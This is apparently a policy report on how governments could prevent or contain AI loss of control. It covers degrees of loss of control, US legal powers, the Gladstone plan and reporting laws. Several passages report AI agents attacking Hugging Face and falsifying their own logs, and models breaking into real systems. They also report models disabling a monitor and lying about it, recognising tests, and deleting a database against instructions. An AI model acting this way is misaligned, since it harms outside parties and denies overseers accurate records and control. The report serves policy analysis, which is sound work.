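# Government Measures Against Loss of Control of AI: Short-Term and Long-Term Options

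## What loss of control means and why governments are acting

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the idea before the technology existed, and California and the European Union have since written it into rules for AI companies. Then, in the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests, which gave governments concrete incidents to respond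 to.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and they count loss of control as a malfunction. In malicious use, a person wants to cause harm and the AI system helps, so the remedy is to stop the person or withhold the help. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody wants the harm and someone can correct it. For example, a doctor notices that a chatbot has given bad medical advice, and the developer corrects the model. Loss of control usually also starts with something nobody intended, but correction fails because the system evades monitoring, resists shutdown or has spread to machines its developer cannot reach. It can overlap with misuse, since someone could instruct a system to escape human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI ought to be free.

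### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust the weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means the amount of calculation and also the specialised chips that perform it. The difference between chips and weights matters for policy because chips are physical objects that officials can count, while weights are a file. Anyone who obtains a copy and has enough chips can run the model, and no one can reliably recall the copies.

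A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and the companies that train such models are frontier developers. They often use their models inside the company well before releasing them as products, and outsiders see little of this internal deployment. Much of it now involves agents, which are models with tools that let them write and run code, search the web and work for hours or days without a person approving each step.

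The internal use of AI that worries people most is AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement is the cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is more guarded. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's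 own early-warning threshold.

### Degrees of loss of control

The Safety Report's definition is much stricter than other official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal even covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared such definitions and concluded that the term should distinguish degrees of loss of control. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but could roughly estimate the damage in money for only 12. They used this estimate as a proxy for both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and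 persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Their lowest degree, deviation, covers harm below roughly $1.4 billion. They took this threshold from a US government assessment of what makes an event national in scale and adjusted it for inflation. In one real case that fits, a coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report's wording, because regaining control was simple. Under the European wording, developers would have to assess and reduce the risk of such cases. A government that adopted the Safety Report's narrower wording would leave them to contracts, insurance and ordinary product law.

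Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. In one scenario from the literature, AI causes electricity blackouts that start in the United States. Because recovery is possible, it makes sense to pay for emergency plans, backup systems and a power to cut an AI system off from networks. The 2026 Safety Report's definition of loss of control would cover the worst of these events, including those where recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2025 edition left the status of such events unclear because it required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

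Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction, which is the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios. Emergency plans are useless afterwards, so a government concerned about this outcome has to rely on prevention, and limits on what companies may build become much easier to justify.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the same work, warns that treating all degrees of loss of control alike invites overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones. That seems right, but the scale has a weakness. Stix and colleagues used one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their method doesn't measure persistence separately. A small program that copies itself from server to server and that nobody can remove might do little damage for years. The scale would class it as a deviation because of its low cost,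 even though it meets the Safety Report's definition of full loss of control. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios the researchers priced came to $30 billion, so none of them is a mere deviation. The category is still useful because some laws cover events that minor.

### Two ways of losing control

The Safety Report focuses on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people who oversee it. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer direct the outcome, even if no system disobeys.

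In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. They discuss work by Jan Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which incentives lead the economy, culture and the state each to drift away from what people want. On a small scale, a ministry might let an AI system draft its decisions on benefit claims, then recommend them, then in practice make them, while dismissing the staff who knew how to do the work. None of this requires superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks (legal definitions vary). Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. So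 broad a definition gives regulators few specific targets. Testing a model before release would not reveal the danger in the ministry, because the danger comes from how the ministry uses the model.

Active loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity together. Bengio and colleagues list the relevant capabilities, which include a system's ability to carry out long plans with tools, recognise a test, mislead people, evade monitoring and copy itself to new machines. They define these terms by a system's outputs and effects, without assuming that it has experiences. Researchers have seen some of these behaviours in the laboratory. In one study, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

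An AI system that is able to cause harm will do so only if it also tends to use that ability. The usual worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. Training can produce this tendency by accident. For example, researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people who graded them, but no more accurate.

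Opportunity depends on how critical the setting is where a system is deployed, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on opportunity because they think the science of capabilities and propensities is too immature to guide governance.

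In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not adapt to surprises. That judgment soon looked outdated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded, according to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

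### The incidents of 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They report a warning sign on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system and led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations while it dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day, agents in the new round were communicating with one another again, which OpenAI had meant to prevent.

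Tens of thousands of agents took part in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack that breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to get the answers to their test. A fault in the test had given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their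 answers on the first night and passed.

The agents' conduct is more troubling than their motive. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined the attack, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gain information for the group. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. These were small trials aimed at the scorer rather than any human reader, but human investigators depend on the same logs. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that takes effect only when a company puts a model on the market would not have covered them.

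OpenAI defined the period under study and could redact the published text. The investigation did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There were so many records that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5% of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out deception in its analysis.

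OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth. In each case, the test instructions told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the access open, and the model broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a separate report by the UK AI Security Institute that the same model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave it internet access.

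In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models had believed their instructions. In September, after a longer study, it withdrew that view and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had stopped on its own after recognising a real target, which looked reassuring in July, but in replays it usually continued. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise itself. These are a company's findings about its own products, and it has signed an agreement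 that gives METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

By the European wording, these incidents were losses of control several times over. They were not by the Safety Report's definition, since people stopped the agents without extreme cost. On Apollo's scale they look like deviations, because the economic damage at Hugging Face was, in Amodei's word, "minimal".

Commentators also disagree about the cause. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company's neglect of basic engineering and regards talk of autonomous machines as a convenient excuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first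 computer emergency response team. That comparison suggests governments should build the capacity to respond and leave experiments legal. Khlaaf's point about prevention is strong, and Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have averted its four cases. Bad engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why agents went ahead with an attack they had identified as out of bounds. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expect similar incidents as agents grow more capable, even with better security.

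### How likely experts think it is

There is no scientific way to calculate the probability of AI "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and people who use the term may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99% or more. By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can remain in control of AI, as they have of electricity and the internet, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which may help explain why the report records the disagreement without trying to settle it.

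Panel surveys give more moderate figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026, before the break-ins became known. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 5% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the median expert gave 62% by 2050. These estimates cover every kind of harm from AI, including deliberate misuse, so the chances for loss of control alone must be lower.

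The incidents should change these estimates somewhat, some more than others. They are strong evidence about propensity, because frontier models attacked outsiders in pursuit of a test score without being told to. They are also good evidence about opportunity, since ordinary mistakes at two careful, well-funded companies gave the models the chance to attack. They offer little evidence about the ability to keep going against determined human opposition, because the agents in the period METR studied were trying to fool a scorer, not to survive. All the attacks also took place in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off. In February, Bengio and colleagues had found too little evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of current systems would grow into a real risk of loss of control, and a handful of incidents during tests does not settle that. Amodei fears a swarm that is just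 as misaligned but more capable, which has not yet appeared. He thinks one could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast that rests on his view of how fast AI is advancing.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A US Senate subcommittee has already responded with a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president presented *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Some forecasters on the expert panel had expected such a response. They doubted that a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to bring protective rules first, so their risk forecasts already assume that governments will act.

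## What makes a policy short-term or long-term

Advice to governments on AI often divides measures into short-term and long-term. These labels combine four separate questions: how soon a government can adopt a measure, how soon it takes effect, how long it is meant to last, and how far it restrains AI development. Quick measures are often severe or meant to last, and severe measures are often not slow.

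For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days in which the models were unavailable worldwide, although Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The measure was quick to adopt, took effect quickly and was soon over, but while it lasted it was about as severe as a measure against a single company's products can be.

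### Four scales

Adoption is the time a government needs to give a measure legal force, assuming that everyone who has to agree is willing. It depends mainly on who has to agree. One official may be able to act alone under existing powers, in hours or weeks. A budget line or a new law needs a legislature's approval, and a treaty needs the agreement of other states, some of them rivals.

Onset is the time from a measure's adoption until it first makes loss of control less likely or less harmful. For a new agency, this period ends when the agency first makes a decision that changes what a developer does, not when the government announces the agency or hires its staff.

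Duration is how long a measure is intended to last. Measures often end sooner than intended, so it also helps to ask what could end them early. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report to the government on an ongoing basis, but President Trump revoked it on taking office less than 15 months later. An executive order is easier to adopt because a president can sign it alone, but it may not last because the next president can cancel it the same way.

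Restraint is the amount of AI development that the measure prevents or delays. Reporting duties and research grants impose almost none. Tests that a model must pass impose more, followed by limits on the pace of development and then outright prohibitions. Restraint depends on coverage as well as strictness. The June letter was very strict but applied to only two models.

Tracking advanced chips is short-term on the first scale and long-term on the second. A government could begin soon, but knowing where the chips are does not stop any AI system from escaping. The knowledge becomes valuable mainly if the government later wants to limit large training runs. An official who ranked measures only by how soon they help would delay tracking, and several years' worth of chips would be uncounted when the limit became urgent.

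A legislature could pass a national ban on superintelligence in a single vote, and the ban would bind domestic companies at once. But it would give lasting protection only if other states joined, which would require slow diplomacy. Otherwise, developers elsewhere could carry on, and pressure to repeal the ban would grow.

Research funding places no restrictions on anyone, and a government can start spending within a budget year. The results may take many years to arrive, but they outlast the grant. Whether they arrive in time depends on how fast AI advances. Research that produces results in 2030 will come too late if Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within a year is right, but it could be well worth funding if he is wrong by several years.

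### The Gladstone action plan

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed US officials on AI, made an early attempt to organise such measures. In late 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation hired it under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone delivered the resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024, after conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and research organisations. The plan addresses both the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and carries a first-page disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government.

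The plan has five "lines of effort". The executive branch would carry out the first in the "near term", meaning one to three years. The president would set up an observatory to monitor advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee those rules, and tighten controls on the supply of chips and other inputs. Harris and colleagues intended these steps to gain time because they feared that events would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

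The government would use that time for the second and third lines. The second is preparedness, which includes training officials, agreeing on warning signs and writing contingency plans. The third is technical standards and funding for safety research. The fourth line needs Congress and is classed as "long term", meaning four years or more. It would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and grant licences. It would also make developers liable under civil and criminal law and define emergency powers. The fifth would write the same safeguards into international law, create an international agency to check compliance and set up a joint regime to control the supply chain.

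In this scheme, whether a measure is "near term" or "long term" depends mostly on which branch of government acts. It has little to do with how restrictive the measure is, since the interim rules were to be mandatory from the start. The five lines also overlap in time. Harris and colleagues wanted some of the diplomacy to begin early, although the agreement it leads to would come last.

The plan's best-known proposal is a legal ceiling on training compute. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes two thresholds. Frontier developers would need government permission to train and deploy models above the lower threshold, and training a model above the higher one would be a crime. The new agency would set the ceiling, raise it as evidence of safety built up, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. The plan's example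 ceiling was just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then among the most capable models. At the time, some companies were planning to use 10 or 100 times more.

Harris and colleagues tie such numbers to the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best in existence. Emergency planners would say how much warning they need, and regulators would choose limits that guarantee it. Their worked example sets a target of 18 months to reach a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. In the simplest case, if the model takes *C* operations to train and an actor can perform *R* operations a month without a licence, breakout takes *C*/*R* months. To keep breakout above 18 months, regulators would have to keep *R* below *C*/18.

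In the same formula, better algorithms reduce *C*. If they halve the compute a model needs, the margin falls to nine months, and the regulator has to halve *R* to restore it. The plan acknowledges that this trend could eventually make it impractical to control AI through compute. One possible remedy is for the agency to block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though the plan admits that this might harm US industry and prove unfeasible. A compute ceiling could therefore lose its effect within a few years even if it stayed in force for decades.

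The plan made two other proposals that were almost as drastic. It recommended that the authorities consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences, and explore allowing chip exports only if the chips have built-in technology that reveals large training runs.

Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold without an outside shock. US policy at the time used thresholds only to trigger reporting and other duties. Allen also wondered whether a ban on publishing model weights would just lead open-source developers to move to Europe.

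Mowshowitz (2024) was more sympathetic in *On the Gladstone Report*, praising the plan's concreteness and overall structure, but found the thresholds too aggressive and doubted that the evidence would convince an informed sceptic. The plan's side replied that every number in it was an illustration, not a recommendation. Mowshowitz fairly answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal despite any disclaimer. The plan's release also looked political, because Beall had left Gladstone and started a campaign-funding group for AI safety that launched the same day. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, his co-author Jeremie Harris insisted that the State Department had asked for neutral technical analysis.

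Nearly three years later, the US government has taken up parts of the plan, usually by other routes and with less force. It has gone furthest on research and preparedness. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan prioritises evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the AI Action Plan's new centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. However, the AI Action Plan also supports open-source AI, so US policy has moved away from Gladstone's advice on the publication of model weights.

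Compute limits have had little success. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies the compute threshold in Biden's executive order as the first in use, but Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed a state bill that contained a threshold. The European Union's AI Act has one, but training above it is still legal and only brings extra duties.

Congress has still not passed the legislation at the core of the plan. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Instead of a licensing agency, the country has what ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme, made up of the letter to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI to hold back its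 GPT-5.6 model, and an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation on new releases. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration had still not published the framework it drew up under that order. This arrangement resembles Gladstone's interim stage without the later stages that would have given it a legal basis.

### What existing US law can support

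How much a government can do quickly depends on the powers it already has. The broadest survey of these powers in US law is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024). It compares existing statutes with a full system of oversight, in which the government would track and license chips and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release. It concludes that current law is not enough for such a system, but lists powers that could support parts of it, some much stronger than others.

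The government's legal authority is strongest when it collects information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry, lets the president do so by regulation or subpoena. Biden used the Act to make developers report on training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests, and the Commerce Department began collecting reports within three months. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument legally dubious, but noted that earlier governments had used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, not for continuous reporting. The Act expires unless Congress renews it. One extension ran to September 2026, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration was still invoking the Act in late October to raise fuel output.

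Section 708 of the same Act, which deserves more attention than it has had, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Rival developers could use it to share safety findings, or even to agree on how fast to scale up their training runs. Without that defence, their lawyers would probably forbid both.

Powers to stop something are much less certain. Title I of the Act lets the president give government orders priority and "allocate" materials and services for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.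 Officials could therefore use the Act to override a developer's safeguards as well as to support them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the further a government demand under the Act goes beyond priority access to an existing product, the harder it is to defend. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. By this argument, an order not to train a model at all would be much harder to defend than a demand for priority access.

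Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline because of export controls. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The head of the department's export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

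Both grounds look strained, since the letter covered every foreign national. Commerce had also advised industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who types a question never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic "released" any technology. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

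Even if the courts accept Commerce's reading, export law is poorly suited to preventing loss of control. It governs what reaches foreigners, so it offers no clear way to stop American staff from running a dangerous model inside an American company. The administration's June request to OpenAI concerned the release of GPT-5.6, but the attack on Hugging Face a month later came from OpenAI's internal tests, which a limit on release does not restrict. Export controls also generally exempt software that its developer has already published.

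The emergency statutes have similar limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only dealings with a foreign element, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 covers certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, so it could conceivably let a president close data centres in a national emergency. No president has used it, and nobody knows whether a court would accept that reading.

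Free speech protections are a further obstacle. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system regardless.

Federal contracts are a more dependable tool, because the president can attach safety conditions to them and courts review such conditions leniently. A developer could avoid the conditions by turning down government work, unless they also barred contractors from dealing with companies that refuse to comply. The Institute for Law & AI calls such a ban novel but likely to hold up in court. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could also treat careless development as an unfair practice and settle with companies one at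 a time. In earlier cases over data, its settlements required outside audits and the deletion of models.

The survey's remaining options are unlikely to succeed. The Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model that can deduce secret weapons data. Copyright suits over more than 100,000 books could in theory lead to damages above $15 billion and briefly halt large training runs.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues for starting with powers like these. It advised Congress to take "small, incremental, iterative steps" rather than wait for a single sweeping law. These steps included a common system for reporting AI harms and near misses, standards for outside audits, clearer liability and easier hiring of technical staff. In a later study, CSET argues that existing agencies offer the most effective route "at least in the near term", because they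 know their sectors and can respond sooner. It used civil aviation as a test case and found that the Federal Aviation Administration has the authority to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but would have to update its rules on matters such as software testing and pilot licensing.

CSET acknowledges weak points, above all the shortage of expert staff and agreed tests. The government may not know what powers it has. In November 2020 the White House budget office asked agencies to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, but CSET could not find any results from that request.

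The argument is persuasive for AI in everyday use. It is also relevant to passive loss of control, since sector regulators already supervise many of the organisations where that could happen. But no sector regulator is responsible for what a model does inside the company developing it, which is where the incidents of July began. The government could have used Section 705 to make OpenAI report on its tests, and a contract condition to require better isolation. Only Congress could give the government a dependable power to stop such a test.

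### Eight measures compared

If everyone who has to consent is willing, eight of the main options compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | Instrument | Adoption | Onset | Intended duration | Restraint on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter about a named model | Existing Commerce Department powers | Hours to days | Hours | Until Commerce is satisfied | Severe, for that model only |
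| Reports from frontier developers | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | Weeks to months | Months, once officials can act on the reports | Indefinite, but the next president can revoke it | Almost none |
| Safety conditions in federal contracts | Executive order and procurement rules | Months | The next round of contracts | Indefinite, but the next president can revoke it | Moderate, for companies that take federal money |
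| Safety research | Budget line | One budget cycle | Years, and uncertain | The length of the grants; results persist | None |
| Chip tracking | Statute or export-licence conditions | Months to years | Mainly when a later limit relies on it | As long as chips remain a bottleneck | None by itself |
| Licensing with a compute ceiling | Statute and a new agency | Years | After the agency has staff and rules | Permanent, but weaker as algorithms improve | Strong below the ceiling, total above it |
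| National ban on superintelligence | Statute | One vote | At once for domestic developers | Permanent, but fragile unless other states join | Total for the systems it covers |
| International limits with inspections | Treaty and an international agency | Years | Once states can check compliance | Indefinite, unless states withdraw | Whatever the parties agree |

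## Government expertise, company reporting and warning signs

The least restrictive measures are those that keep a government informed about AI development. The government can hire technical staff, fund safety research, require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. Few people dispute that well-informed officials respond better. It is less certain that disclosure also makes companies more careful, and the new American state laws on frontier AI rely heavily on disclosure.

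### Expertise inside government

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. Those companies lack expertise in national security and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the country as a whole. They share some information voluntarily, but CNAS expects this to become inadequate as the disadvantages of openness grow for them.

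The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who can test frontier models, so officials don't have to rely on developers' claims about what the models can do. Both institutes need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models.

CAISI now does this work regularly. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study, with the British institute, of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The audit found no public record of how other agencies use the results when they buy AI systems or protect infrastructure. All three models are Chinese, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from inside an American company, mostly from copies of an unreleased model. Officials can learn little about that kind of danger from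 evaluations like these.

CNAS recommends making CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risks and funding it accordingly. It also calls for developers to share more information with the government and for a federal law to protect whistleblowers. Its most useful suggestion may be that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. Preparing the plan would take little more than staff time, and Congress would have a carefully considered proposal ready after an incident, when it is most likely to act.

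Congress has also required the Secretary of Defense, through the US defence act for 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to study how AI could develop towards artificial general intelligence, a term the section doesn't define, and what adversaries might do with it. The committee must also write a strategy for the department's use of advanced AI, including how humans could override it. The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

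The work on overriding AI is relevant to passive loss of control, because a commander could come to depend on AI advice as easily as a civilian ministry could. But the named members are all defence officials, and the committee's duties don't include finding out what happens inside AI companies.

### Research on loss of control

Nobody yet knows some of what governments need to know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper describes risk assessment for loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

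One priority is to develop tests that still work when a model recognises them. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. This is a serious problem for government testing institutes, since a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Casper and Mindermann also want researchers to measure each of the abilities a model would need to escape, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown, and to agree on clear red lines.

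Another priority is to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because developers now automate much of their internal oversight. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem when they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. A related aim is to keep models' step-by-step reasoning honest and readable. Without such reasoning, the investigators would have found it much harder to work out why the agents attacked.

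The group also calls for ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, and for secure systems that alert outside authorities when a model in internal use crosses a regulatory threshold. If these systems worked, regulators would depend less on what companies tell them.

Casper and Mindermann think better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Most governments take longer than that to design a grant programme and pay out the money, so a government that accepts this timescale would do better to expand institutes that already have staff and access to models. Better science is only part of the answer. The Singapore group says developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and it therefore calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

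### What companies must publish and report

State reporting laws are meant to supply those incentives. They grew out of the failure of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. California adopted the idea in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

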